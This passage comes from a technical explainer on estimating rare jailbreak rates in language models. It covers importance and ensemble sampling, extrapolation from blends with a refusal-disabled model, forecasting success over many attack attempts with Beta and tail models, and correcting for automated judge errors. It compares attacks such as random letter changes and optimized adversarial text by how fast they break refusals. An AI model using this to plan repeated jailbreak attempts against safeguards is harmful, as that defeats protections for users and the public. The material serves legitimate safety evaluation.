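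Their own method, weighted ensemble sampling, doesn't need a second model. It starts many responses from the target, each with an equal share of the total weight. Every few tokens, it sorts the unfinished responses into groups according to how likely they seem to end in unsafe output. It then copies responses in sparse groups and drops some in crowded ones, keeping each group's total weight the same. For instance, if a group contains a single response with a weight of 1/1,000, the method might replace it with 100 copies that have a weight of 1/100,000 each and continue separately. The estimate is the total weight of the responses that end up unsafe. It is unbiased whatever rule sorts the responses, although a poor rule increases the variance.

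On the Llama requests, the best version had errors of 14%, 16% and 26%, about what would be expected from plain sampling. In a harder test, the small story-writing model produced toxic text about once in 80,000 samples. Sorting unfinished stories by the model's internal activations early on, and by toxicity score later, was about twice as efficient as plain sampling. Sorting by score alone was less than half as efficient as plain sampling, probably because it is hard to predict from a story's first few words how it will end. Even with the better version, using 14,336 samples per run, the estimates had a standard deviation larger than the rate itself.

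Larger efficiency gains are possible when the failure is simple enough to define exactly. Yang and colleagues train the sampling model instead of steering it, rewarding progress toward the failure and penalizing departures from the target model's behavior. They argue that steering methods require examples of the failure, which may be hard to get. They tested more than 300 events, with probabilities as low as one in a billion, on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. For events such as the appearance of particular tokens, when the probability was below one in 10 million, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included. With 128 samples on GPT-2, 95% of estimates for such events were typically within a factor of 16 of the true probability, which is useful for telling one in a million from one in a billion. However, harmful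 output is much harder to capture in a training signal than the presence of a token.

### Extrapolating from models in between

An informal proposal from 2026 does without weights. It measures how often a series of intermediate models comply with a harmful request, and extends the trend to the target. Before choosing each token, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible token. The method blends the target's logits with those of a version whose refusals have been largely disabled:

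$$\text{logits}(\alpha)=\alpha\,\text{logits}_{\text{target}}+(1-\alpha)\,\text{logits}_{\text{unsafe}}.$$

The blend is the target at $\alpha=1$ and the unsafe version at $\alpha=0$. The evaluator starts near the target and lowers $\alpha$ in steps of 0.05, taking 10 responses at each step, until the blend complies at least half the time. The evaluator then raises $\alpha$ again, taking up to 100 responses per step, and stops when none complies. In the examples tested, the logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly linearly as $\alpha$ increased, once the rate was below 50%. The evaluator therefore fits a line and extends it to $\alpha=1$ to estimate the target's compliance rate.

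Suppose the evaluator measures just two points, and the blend complies 30% of the time at $\alpha=0.6$ and 3% at $\alpha=0.8$. The rate falls by a factor of ten between them, so extending the line another 0.2 gives an estimate of 0.3% for the target. Extrapolation magnifies small errors. If the evaluator saw one compliant response in 100 at $\alpha=0.8$ instead of three, the estimate would be 0.03%, and with five it would be 0.8%. Using more points reduces this noise, but can't show whether the line stays straight beyond the last point measured.

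The proposal was tested with Qwen 3 4B and 200 requests from HarmBench, another benchmark of harmful requests. The test included only requests that the model refused 100 times in a row. The task was to separate those it complied with at least once in 100,000 responses from those it always refused. Success was measured by the chance that a random request from the first group would get a higher estimate than one from the second. By this measure, the method reportedly matched plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer responses, and it beat importance sampling.

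This tests ranking rather than accuracy, so the result would be the same if every estimate were 100 times too low. The importance sampler in the comparison drew its responses directly from the unsafe version, without the mixing, switching and tuning that Angell and colleagues use to control the weights. The thirtyfold figure therefore can't be compared directly with their 10- to 20-fold saving. It also comes from only one small model.

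A commenter on the proposal objected that the unsafe version may fail in different ways from the target. For the prompt with two kinds of unsafe response, blending in more of a model that never warns makes immediate compliance more common but does little to increase unsafe responses that warn first. The trend therefore follows immediate compliance and leads to an estimate near 0.00002 instead of 0.0001, even though the line can fit every measured point.

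The same commenter suggested limiting how much more likely any token can be under the blend than under the target. Multiplying these limits over a response caps how much more likely the blend can make any outcome. If the cap is 1,000 and the blend produces unsafe output 10% of the time, the target must do so at least 0.01% of the time. This lower bound holds even if the two models fail in different ways. But showing that the target is safe requires an upper bound, which the cap doesn't provide. The proposers liked the idea but considered it closer to importance sampling than to their own method.

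### What an outside evaluator can do

The methods need different kinds of access to the target:

| Method | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Prompts in, responses out |
| Weighted ensemble, sorted by a score | Ability to continue an unfinished response |
| Weighted ensemble, sorted by activations | The same, plus internal activations |
| Importance sampling with a separate model | The target's probability for any text supplied |
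| Importance sampling with a steered model | Weights, activations and token probabilities |
| Importance sampling with a trained model | Weights to start from, and token probabilities |
| Extrapolation along blended models | Logits of the target and of an unsafe version at every token |

A developer has all of this for its own models, and anyone has it for open-weight ones. An outside evaluator who can only send prompts and read responses can't compute an importance weight for any response. If the interface also reports the probability of text the evaluator supplies, the evaluator could sample from an unrelated open-weight model, but its wording would probably differ so much from the target's that the weights would be very uneven. Angell and colleagues leave methods that need only token probabilities and the ability to start a response to future work.

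The evaluator does control the prompts, and can select them with unequal probabilities without access to the target's internals. For a single-attempt rate over a population of prompts, this also addresses the error that comes from testing only a sample of prompts, which sampling responses more efficiently does not reduce. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 has $p(x)=0.1$ and the rest never succeed. The single-attempt rate is 0.0001, but a random sample of 100 prompts has a 90% chance of missing every dangerous one, in which case even measuring $p(x)$ perfectly for all 100 would give an estimate of zero.

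Now suppose an evaluator has a large pool of prompts with a single-attempt rate of 0.0001 and a classifier that flags 1% of them as promising. The flagged prompts account for 90% of the rate, so attempts on them succeed about 0.9% of the time. With 100,000 attempts on random prompts from the whole pool, the relative standard error is 32%. If the evaluator instead makes 50,000 attempts on random flagged prompts and 50,000 on random unflagged ones, then weights the two success rates by 1% and 99%, the relative standard error falls to 15%. Random sampling from the whole pool would need more than four times as many attempts to match that.

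Most of the remaining error comes from the unflagged prompts, where the evaluator expects only 0.5 jailbreaks in 50,000 attempts. There is a 60% chance of seeing none, in which case the estimate will usually be a little low. But this design tests the unflagged prompts directly, unlike an importance sampler that never produces one type of response. If each of the 50,000 attempts used a different random unflagged prompt and none succeeded, the 95% upper bound on the jailbreak rate among unflagged prompts would be 0.006%, however poor the classifier is.

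## Can a small test predict the rate after many more attempts?

Two populations of prompts can have the same 1% jailbreak rate on a single attempt but very different rates after many attempts. If every prompt has $p=0.01$, 99.996% of them yield unsafe output at least once in 1,000 attempts. If 1% of prompts always yield unsafe output and the rest never do, the rate within 1,000 attempts is still 1%. An evaluator who tries each prompt once gets the same results on average from both populations, and so can't tell which rate to expect after 1,000 attempts.

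The answer depends on how $p$ varies across prompts, especially on how many prompts have a $p$ just above zero. These prompts are the hardest to measure. A prompt with $p=0.001$ will usually produce no success in 100 attempts, just like a prompt with $p=0$, but it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

The simplest forecast replaces each unknown $p(x_i)$ with the observed share of successful attempts, $\hat p_i$, and averages $1-(1-\hat p_i)^K$ over the prompts. A prompt with no success so far has $\hat p_i=0$ and counts as safe however large $K$ is, so the forecast can never exceed the share of prompts with at least one success so far. In the two-group population, 100 attempts per prompt produce at least one success for 81.7% of prompts on average. The forecast for 1,000 attempts is also about 81.7%, while the true rate is almost 100%.

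### Modeling the spread of success probabilities

Feng and colleagues avoid this problem with a method called SABER, which assumes that the values of $p(x)$ follow a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1, with density proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$ and average $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. The fraction of prompts with $p$ below a small number $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{\alpha}$. For a given average, a smaller $\alpha$ therefore means more prompts that hardly ever succeed. Two Beta distributions with an average of 1% fill in the range between the extreme populations:

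| Population, all with a single-attempt rate of 1% | Within 10 attempts | Within 100 | Within 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt has p = 0.01 | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.996% |
| Beta with α = 1, β = 99 | 9.2% | 50.3% | 91.0% |
| Beta with α = 0.1, β = 9.9 | 7.0% | 21.7% | 37.3% |
| 1% of prompts always succeed, the rest never do | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Under the Beta model, the fraction of prompts that survive $K$ attempts has an exact formula, which simplifies when $K$ is large:

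$$E\big[(1-p)^K\big]=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+K)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+K)}\approx\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,K^{-\alpha}.$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The result is a power law because most prompts that survive $K$ attempts have $p$ below about $1/K$, and the share of all prompts with $p$ that low is proportional to $K^{-\alpha}$. Making ten times as many attempts leaves 32% of the previous survivors when $\alpha=0.5$ and 79% when $\alpha=0.1$.

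To estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the evaluator makes $m$ attempts on every prompt and chooses the values that make the observed success counts most likely. This fit accounts for the noise in each count. For example, the lack of any success in 100 attempts on a prompt is evidence that its $p$ is small, but $p$ may still be above zero.

The evaluator could put both fitted numbers into the power law, but Feng and colleagues usually got better results by starting from the rate they had already measured. Write $\hat R_m$ for the observed jailbreak rate within $m$ attempts. Their anchored estimator is

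$$\hat R_K=1-(1-\hat R_m)\left(\frac mK\right)^{\hat\alpha}.$$

Suppose 60% of prompts succeed within 100 attempts and the fitted $\alpha$ is 0.5. The 40% that have not succeeded should shrink by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$ over the next 900 attempts, to 12.6%, so the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 87.4%. If $\alpha$ were 0.4 or 0.6, the forecast would be 84.1% or 90.0%. Feng and colleagues build their confidence interval from the uncertainty in $\alpha$ alone. The 60% is also an estimate, so the interval is somewhat too narrow.

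An attack with a lower single-attempt rate can overtake another after more attempts if its exponent $\alpha$ is larger. Against GPT-4.1 mini, an attack that adds text from a specially trained model had a higher single-attempt rate (about 27%, according to the fitted distributions) than one that randomly alters letters (about 15%). But the first attack had $\alpha=0.16$ and the second $\alpha=0.37$, and the second was ahead by the fifteenth attempt. Within 1,000 attempts, the second attack jailbroke 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the first.

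### How well SABER predicted 1,000 attempts from 100

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. They combined three attacks, two target models and two judges, and made 10,000 attempts per request for each of the 12 combinations, which gave them an accurate value for the rate within 1,000 attempts. Then they drew 100 of the 10,000 results for each request at random, used only those to predict the rate, and repeated this five times. Some of the results were:

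| Attack and target | Judge | True rate within 1,000 | Forecast from observed shares | SABER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained text generator, GPT-4.1 mini | HarmBench classifier | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| Random letter changes, GPT-4.1 mini | HarmBench classifier | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| Random letter changes, GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 88.6% | 67.0% | 82.5% |
| Random letter changes, Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4.1 mini | 88.0% | 65.4% | 88.9% |
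| Rewriting by a reasoning model, Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench classifier | 98.7% | 86.5% | 96.4% |

Over all 12 combinations, SABER's average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the forecast from observed shares. In another comparison at the same budget, the paper reports errors of 9.4 points for the simpler forecast and 1.8 for SABER. The 1.66 figure is based on the average forecast from five runs, so a single run would typically miss by a little more. The forecasts were also for the same 159 requests that supplied the data. When Feng and colleagues fitted the model to only 40 of the requests, the error rose to 2.9 points.

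SABER's forecast was too low in nine of the 12 combinations and too high in two. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it tends to underestimate, which is more dangerous in a safety test than overestimating. The Beta assumption passed a statistical check in nine combinations. Feng and colleagues attribute the failed checks to borderline results or to unusually many requests with success rates near 0 or 1.

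No check of this kind can establish how $p$ is distributed very close to zero. A Beta distribution has no prompts at exactly $p=0$, so the forecast always approaches 100% as $K$ grows. If half of the 40% of prompts that failed all 100 attempts in the example can never succeed, the rate will never exceed 80%, and the forecast of 87.4% is too high. Feng and colleagues describe an extension that allows for a fraction of prompts that never succeed, but a test of 100 attempts has little power to distinguish these from prompts with $p=0.0001$.

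Assuming the wrong distribution shape can also make a forecast too high for one number of attempts and too low for another. A Beta distribution with the same average and variance as the two-group population has $\alpha=0.55$. Anchored at the true rate within ten attempts, 54.7%, it predicts 87.3% within 100 attempts, where the true rate is 81.7%, and 96.4% within 1,000, where the true rate is almost 100%. An evaluator with 100 attempts per prompt can catch some such errors by fitting the model to the first ten and comparing its forecast for 100 with the observed rate.

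Forecasting the number of attempts needed to reach a given rate is riskier. Solving the anchored formula for $K$ gives

$$\hat K=m\left(\frac{1-\hat R_m}{1-\tau}\right)^{1/\hat\alpha}$$

for a target rate $\tau$. In the example with 60% after 100 attempts, reaching 95% should take 6,400 attempts if $\alpha=0.5$, but 18,100 if $\alpha=0.4$ and 3,200 if $\alpha=0.6$. Feng and colleagues report three such forecasts from 200 attempts per request. They predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts where the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These are good results, but none of the true numbers was more than two and a half times the number of attempts already made.

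### Attempts per prompt under a fixed total

One attempt per prompt is best for estimating a single-attempt rate, but SABER requires repeated attempts to measure the spread of $p$. Making many attempts on only a few prompts is wasteful, because $\alpha$ describes the population of prompts and estimating it takes many of them.

Feng and colleagues show that, for a total of $B$ attempts, the large-sample variance of $\hat\alpha$ has the form $g(\alpha,\beta,m)/B$. The best number of attempts per prompt therefore depends on the population but not on the budget, so an evaluator with twice the budget should test twice as many prompts. In a simulation with $\alpha=0.4$, $\beta=4$ and 10,000 total attempts, the estimate of $\alpha$ was most precise with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 prompts. For $\beta$, about five attempts per prompt were best.

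The HarmBench experiments gave a similar but less clear picture. These are the average forecast errors for two budgets:

| Total attempts | 40 requests | 80 requests | 159 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 8,000 | 2.27 points | 2.19 points | 2.15 points |
| About 800 | 3.46 points | 2.98 points | 3.42 points |

(The paper gives the totals as 80,000 and 8,000, but multiplying its numbers of requests and attempts gives 8,000 and 800.) With the larger budget, the split between requests and attempts hardly mattered. With the smaller one, ten attempts on each of 80 requests did better than five on each of 159 or 20 on each of 40. Once an evaluator has used every available request, the rest of the budget can only go into more attempts per request. In a simulation with 159 prompts, 50 attempts per prompt gave estimates of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ almost as precise as 1,000 did.

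Giving every prompt the same number of attempts also helps. Forecasts became less accurate when Feng and colleagues varied the number at random while keeping the average the same. They offer a Python package for the method.

### From a small sample to the worst prompts in deployment

SABER keeps the prompts fixed and adds attempts, so its forecasts depend on the prompts with the lowest $p$. But a deployed model receives a growing number of different prompts, and the danger comes from those with the highest $p$. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate the upper end of the distribution of $p$ in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

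Let $Q(N)$ be the value of $p$ that one prompt in $N$ exceeds. The highest $p$ among $N$ random prompts should be near $Q(N)$. An evaluator with 1,000 test prompts can measure $Q(100)$ fairly well and $Q(1{,}000)$ roughly, but must extrapolate to estimate $Q(100{,}000)$.

Jones and colleagues first convert each prompt's probability to a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$ but has no upper limit. They then assume that the logarithm of the share of prompts above a score falls in a straight line once the score is high enough:

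$$\log P(\psi(X)>s)=as+b,\qquad a<0.$$

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share to $1/N$ and converting back to probabilities gives

$$-\log Q(N)=e^{b/a}\,N^{1/a}.$$

Since $a$ is negative, the right-hand side shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in $N$. Suppose the top 1% of test prompts have $p$ above $10^{-6}$ and the top 0.1% have $p$ above $10^{-4}$. The magnitude of the exponent falls from 6 to 4, so each tenfold increase in $N$ multiplies it by two thirds. One prompt in 10,000 should then have $p$ above $10^{-2.67}$, or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 should have $p$ above $10^{-1.78}$, or 1.7%. The forecast is sensitive to the few prompts it is based on. If the top 0.1% had $p$ above 1 in 20,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for one prompt in 100,000 would drop from 1.7% to 0.6%.

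The straight line comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws tends toward one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, whose upper tail falls exponentially. They justify this choice by analogy with the regular fall in a model's prediction error during training, so the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

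For their main tests, they had a language model write 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. To avoid sampling billions of responses, they calculated the probability that the target model would give one particular harmful sentence, or one key word in it. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of the prompts and compared them with results for much larger sets. The alternative method fitted a normal distribution to the scores of all the test prompts. Converted to factors, the average errors on a logarithmic scale were:

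| Forecast | Tail formula | Normal distribution of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts | Factor of 47 | Factor of 235 |
| Share of prompts above a given probability | Factor of 6 | Factor of 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response when 10,000 to 500,000 prompts are each tried once | Factor of 19 | Factor of 330 |

The normal distribution did worse because it fits most of the prompts, which are a poor guide to the extremes. It also underestimated the highest probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail formula.

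The average error was a factor of 47, yet 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of at least 2,500 on average. The tail formula is usually informative but sometimes badly wrong, and the method doesn't yet provide an uncertainty estimate that evaluators could use to spot the bad forecasts. Using more test prompts reduced the error. With 1,000 of them, forecasts for 90,000 prompts were off by a factor of 16 on average.

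In a smaller experiment that was closer to an ordinary jailbreak test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each for a key word. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 17 percentage points and were right 75% of the time about whether it would exceed one half. To reduce the number of samples needed, they suggest stopping early on prompts that are unlikely to reach the top ten, or using importance sampling.

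They also used the forecasts to decide whether to spend a red-teaming budget on many prompts from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one, aiming to find the single most effective prompt. Choosing by forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was more often better. It was right in 79% of cases where the two options differed by a factor of more than 100.

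These forecasts all assume that the test prompts and the deployment prompts come from the same distribution. This was true in the experiments because a single instruction generated both sets for each topic. In deployment, however, users change their habits and attackers adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues leave such shifts to later work and suggest that developers draw test prompts from past usage or a small trial release.

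Even without a shift, the prediction holds only if the dangerous prompts lie on the same smooth tail as the ones already tested. If only a few rare prompts ever work, a small sample will probably miss them all, leaving the evaluator no trend to extrapolate.

### Does the jailbreak rate follow a power law?

SABER's forecast depends on $\alpha$ staying the same from 100 attempts to 1,000. Earlier work by Hughes and colleagues, who repeatedly reworded prompts at random, gave some reason to expect this. They found that $\log(-\log R_K)$ falls roughly in a straight line as $\log K$ increases. When the rate $R_K$ is close to 1, $-\log R_K$ nearly equals the surviving fraction $1-R_K$, so a straight line means the surviving fraction follows a power law in $K$.

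In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) found a different pattern under stronger attacks. They added adversarial text to requests and optimized it to defeat a model's refusals. A model they call GPT-Turbo-4.5 still gave an approximately straight line, but for Llama 3.2 3B, a much weaker model, the surviving fraction fell faster than any power law.

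Their explanation, from a group at Harvard, concerns the safest prompts. Let $p_{\min}$ be the lowest success probability in the population, and suppose the number of prompts just above it follows a power law with exponent $\nu$. For large $K$, the surviving fraction is then approximately

$$1-R_K\approx C\,K^{-\nu}\,(1-p_{\min})^K.$$

If $p_{\min}=0$, the last factor is 1 and only the power law remains. SABER's Beta model is a special case with $\nu=\alpha$. If $p_{\min}$ is above zero, even the safest prompt has a fixed chance of success on each attempt, and the last factor eventually dominates. With $p_{\min}=0.01$ and $\nu=0.5$, going from 100 attempts to 1,000 reduces the surviving fraction by a factor of about 27,000, compared with 3.2 under the power law alone.

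For Llama 3.2 3B, the safest requests had a success probability of practically zero without an attack and about 10% under one of the optimized attacks. Halder and colleagues conclude that the shape of the curve depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training. They also draw an analogy with disordered magnets, in which an attack acts like a magnetic field that pulls responses toward unsafe regions. The jailbreak rate grows polynomially under a weak field and exponentially under a strong one. The analogy shows that a single cause could produce both kinds of growth, but not that $p_{\min}$ is above zero for any real population of prompts.

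Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, published in September, disputes both the fixed power law and this explanation of the exponential regime. He compares a jailbreak to a particle escaping from a trap. Each request $x$ has a baseline barrier $b_x$, each random perturbation of it adds a barrier of random height $h$, and a response at temperature $T$ gets over both with probability

$$e^{-b_x-h/T},$$

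capped at 1. Five numbers describe a model under a given attack. They are the average and spread of the baseline barriers, the average and spread of the requests' sensitivity to perturbation, and the correlation between baseline and sensitivity.

Across requests, $-\log p(x)$ is therefore approximately normally distributed. This distribution gives fewer requests with extremely low $p(x)$ than a Beta distribution does, so as $K$ grows, each further tenfold increase in attempts jailbreaks a larger share of the remaining requests. The exponent rises slowly, roughly in proportion to $\log K$, and never settles at a fixed value.

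Biroli measured the exponent on up to 400 harmful requests with 10,000 perturbations each. For Qwen2.5 7B, it rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.49 at 100, 0.74 at 1,000 and 0.89 at 3,000. A Beta model's exponent also rises at first, but it levels off at $\alpha$ once $K$ is well above $\beta$. A rising exponent would help explain why SABER's forecasts tend to be too low, since an exponent fitted to the first 100 attempts would be too small for the next 900.

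He fitted both models to results from up to 100 perturbations and used them to predict the surviving fraction at 10,000. For two Qwen models, his model's predictions were off by a factor of about 1.2, while the Beta model's were off by factors of 1.6 and 1.9. His model was also more accurate with a stricter judge.

This comparison supports Biroli's curve more than it supports forecasting from a small test. He sampled 300 responses to each of the 100 perturbations, so the fit used 12 million responses, three times as many as the 4 million in the experiment it predicted. For the smaller Qwen model, the Beta model was equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, after which fewer than one request in 1,000 would not yet have been jailbroken. A factor of 1.6 in that fraction changes the jailbreak rate by much less than one percentage point. The choice between Biroli's curve and the Beta model may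 therefore hardly matter to an evaluator who wants the rate to within a few points, but it certainly matters to one who wants to know how many attempts the last few requests will take.

Biroli attributes the exponential regime to the limited number of requests. On a fixed set of $n$ prompts, the expected surviving fraction is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(1-p_i)^K.$$

After enough attempts, the prompt with the lowest $p_i$ contributes nearly all of this sum, and the chance that a single prompt fails every attempt falls exponentially. The sum must therefore eventually decline exponentially on any finite benchmark where every prompt can succeed, whatever population the prompts come from. For the smaller Qwen model, the exponential decline began after about 110 attempts. When Biroli repeated the analysis on random subsets of the requests, larger subsets followed the population curve for more attempts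 before diverging from it.

The exponential decline is real for the benchmark itself, but it would be a mistake to apply it to a wider population, which may contain harder prompts than any in the set. It is still unclear whether Halder and colleagues made this mistake. Biroli tested only random noise and random character changes, and he states that his model does not cover the optimized attacks that Halder and colleagues used. Such an attack might raise every prompt's $p$ above some minimum.

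The curve's shape also depends on how effort is measured. Chandrasekaran (2026) measures the attacker's computation instead of the number of attempts, and fits a curve that approaches a ceiling exponentially. That result doesn't contradict a power law in attempts, because different attacks use different amounts of computation per attempt.

### What data would settle the dispute

The three accounts differ most clearly in what should happen to the hardest prompt as the evaluator adds more prompts from the same population:

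| Account | Surviving fraction in the population | Lowest p in the sample as prompts are added |
|---|---|---|
| Beta model | Power law with a fixed exponent at large K | Falls toward zero, by a factor of about 100 per tenfold increase if α = 0.5 |
| Trap model | Exponent keeps rising with log K | Falls toward zero, but more slowly |
| Minimum above zero | Exponential at large K | Levels off at the minimum |

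To settle this, an evaluator could apply the Harvard study's optimized attacks to several thousand randomly drawn prompts, with enough attempts to measure the hardest ones, and then repeat Biroli's subset analysis. If the exponential decline keeps starting later as the set grows, the set's size is causing it, but if the starting point stops moving, there is probably a real minimum.

The difference may be hard to see. With the trap model's fitted values for the smaller Qwen model, going from 400 prompts to 4,000 would move the start of the decline only from about 110 attempts to about 160. With the values from the stricter judge, the start would move from about 21,000 attempts to about 45,000. That shift is clearer but takes far more attempts to observe.

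Noise can also make a prompt look harder than it is. If every one of 400 prompts had $p=0.1$ and the evaluator made 100 attempts on each, the lowest observed share would typically be 2% or 3%. The evaluator should therefore choose the hardest prompts from one set of attempts and measure them again with new attempts.

A person would also have to check the recorded jailbreaks on those prompts. Biroli did this for the 20 hardest requests on the smaller Qwen model by sampling responses that only the more lenient of his two judges had labeled unsafe. Of the 97 he could classify, two were harmful. On these requests, that judge wrongly flagged about 1.4% of responses, which is enough to make almost any prompt look jailbroken within 300 attempts even if the model never complies. Such false alarms set a minimum for every measured $p$, which produces the same exponential decline as a real minimum would.

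## How do the judge's mistakes change the rate?

The estimates so far mostly treat the judge's labels as correct. But judges miss some jailbreaks and flag some harmless responses, and when jailbreaks are rare, these false alarms can outnumber the real jailbreaks. More attempts don't help, because the estimate converges to the rate at which the judge flags responses instead of the jailbreak rate. To correct for this, the evaluator needs people to label some of the responses, and how the evaluator picks those responses matters a great deal.

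### From the true rate to the observed one

The false-positive rate $a$ is the probability that the judge flags a safe response as unsafe. The false-negative rate $b$ is the probability that it passes an unsafe one. If the true single-attempt rate is $\mu$, the judge flags a share $1-b$ of the unsafe responses and a share $a$ of the safe ones, so the observed rate is

$$q=(1-b)\mu+a(1-\mu)=a+(1-a-b)\mu.$$

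Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, ranked frontier models by how well they resist jailbreaks and checked their automated judge against human labels. The judge combines three scores from GPT-5.4 mini and flags a response only if all three are high enough. In the sample of responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, it flagged 4 of 87 safe responses (4.6%) and missed 21 of 85 unsafe ones (24.7%). Taken at face value, these error rates give:

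| True rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.6% |
| 1% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 11.7% |
| 15.7% | 15.7% |
| 50% | 39.9% |
| 100% | 75.3% |

The two kinds of error cancel when the true rate is $a/(a+b)$, or 15.7% here. The observed rate is too high when the true rate is below that point and too low when it is above. The errors also make improvements look smaller. If a developer cuts the true rate from 10% to 1%, the observed rate falls by only about half.

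### How the audit chose its responses

These error rates come from a sample that Timm and colleagues selected partly by the judge's verdicts. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, they balanced the sample between responses the judge had flagged and responses it had passed. The Gemini part contains 68 flagged responses, of which 64 were unsafe, and 104 passed responses, of which 21 were unsafe.

Such a sample represents flagged responses and passed responses fairly, but the false-positive and false-negative rates depend on the proportion of each. Suppose the judge had flagged only 10% of the Gemini responses in the original pool. Out of 1,000 responses, the 100 flagged would include about 6 false alarms, and the 900 passed would include about 182 missed jailbreaks. The false-positive rate would be 0.8% instead of 4.6%, and the false-negative rate 66% instead of 24.7%. The published figures therefore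 describe a pool in which the judge flags about 40% of responses, as in the sample.

For Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the team drew 100 random responses from each model, which avoids this problem. The judge wrongly flagged none of the Claude responses and two of the GPT-5.5 responses. Neither sample contained a real jailbreak, so the team could not measure how often the judge misses one.

The team also rechecked the human labels, but only where they disagreed with the judge. Reviewers who didn't know either verdict relabeled 84 responses and found that the first labeler had been wrong on 18 of them. This lowered the overall false-negative rate from 28.5% to 23.6%. Rechecking only disagreements can only lower the judge's measured error count, so the final figures probably understate its errors somewhat.

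The miss rate also seems to depend on the attack. A jailbreak counts as universal on the leaderboard if the judge marks it as successful on at least 75% of the requests in some domain of harm. If the judge missed 24.7% of unsafe responses under every attack, even an attack that always worked would score only about 75%. Yet 231 of the 500 expert-designed attacks met the threshold on Gemini, so the judge probably missed a smaller share of unsafe responses under the strongest attacks than in the audit sample. False alarms are an unlikely explanation, since a useless attack would need 54 of them on 72 requests to meet the threshold.

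### False alarms over many attempts

False alarms add up over repeated attempts, as Biroli's check of the hardest requests suggested. If false alarms are independent and 2% of safe responses trigger one, the chance that a prompt that never yields unsafe output gets flagged within 100 attempts is

$$1-0.98^{100}=86.7\%.$$

For a prompt that sometimes works, the judge flags each attempt with probability $r(x)=a+(1-a-b)p(x)$, and the observed rate within $K$ attempts is the average of $1-(1-r(x))^K$. With false-positive and false-negative rates of 2% and 25%, the two-group population gives:

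| Attempts per prompt | True rate | Observed rate | Observed rate if no prompt ever works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 20.6% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 54.7% | 61.7% | 18.3% |
| 100 | 81.7% | 96.9% | 86.7% |

The same judge makes the estimated rate too low with one attempt per prompt and too high with ten. Misses matter less with more attempts, because an easy prompt soon produces another unsafe response that the judge catches. False alarms matter more, because a single one is enough to count the prompt as jailbroken.

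The 86.7% figure holds only if the judge's errors are independent from one attempt to the next. If the judge instead wrongly flags every response to 2% of safe prompts and no responses to the rest, the share of safe prompts flagged stays at 2% however many attempts the evaluator makes. Real judges probably fall somewhere in between. An evaluator can find out where a particular judge falls by running many attempts on prompts that people have confirmed to be harmless in practice.

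Stopping at each prompt's first flag hides the judge's false alarms, because a prompt that never works and an easy one both leave a record with one flagged response. Over 100 attempts without stopping, the judge would flag the prompt that never works about 2 times and the easy one about 38 times. Hard prompts would get 2.7 flags on average, too close to 2 to distinguish them from prompts that never work. For a hard prompt, nearly three quarters of first flags are false alarms.

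In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) found this effect in real attacks. On a small Gemma model, an attack that makes up to 10,000 randomly altered attempts per request had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest once they multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision for that attack. Precision here is the share of flagged responses that people also considered harmful. They recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

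Their adjustment is reasonable for a test that stops at the first flag, but it lowers the rate too much if the test continues after that. For example, if a prompt has ten flagged responses and each has an independent 20% chance of being unsafe, there is an 89% chance that at least one is unsafe.

It is more reliable to have a person check each flagged response and continue the attack after a false alarm. At the 2% false-positive rate, a prompt that never works needs about two such checks per 100 attempts. Checking removes the false positives but not the misses, so the measured rate is a lower bound. In the two-group population, it would be 53.2% within ten attempts and 76.4% within 100.

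### Inverting the formula

If the evaluator knows $a$ and $b$, solving the first formula for $\mu$ recovers the true single-attempt rate:

$$\hat\mu_{RG}=\frac{\hat q-a}{1-a-b}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models used as judges. With the Gemini figures, the correction brings an observed rate of 11.7% back to 10%.

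In practice, the evaluator has to estimate $a$ from $m_0$ safe responses and $b$ from $m_1$ unsafe ones, all labeled by hand. If the judge also labels $n$ other independent responses, the variance is approximately

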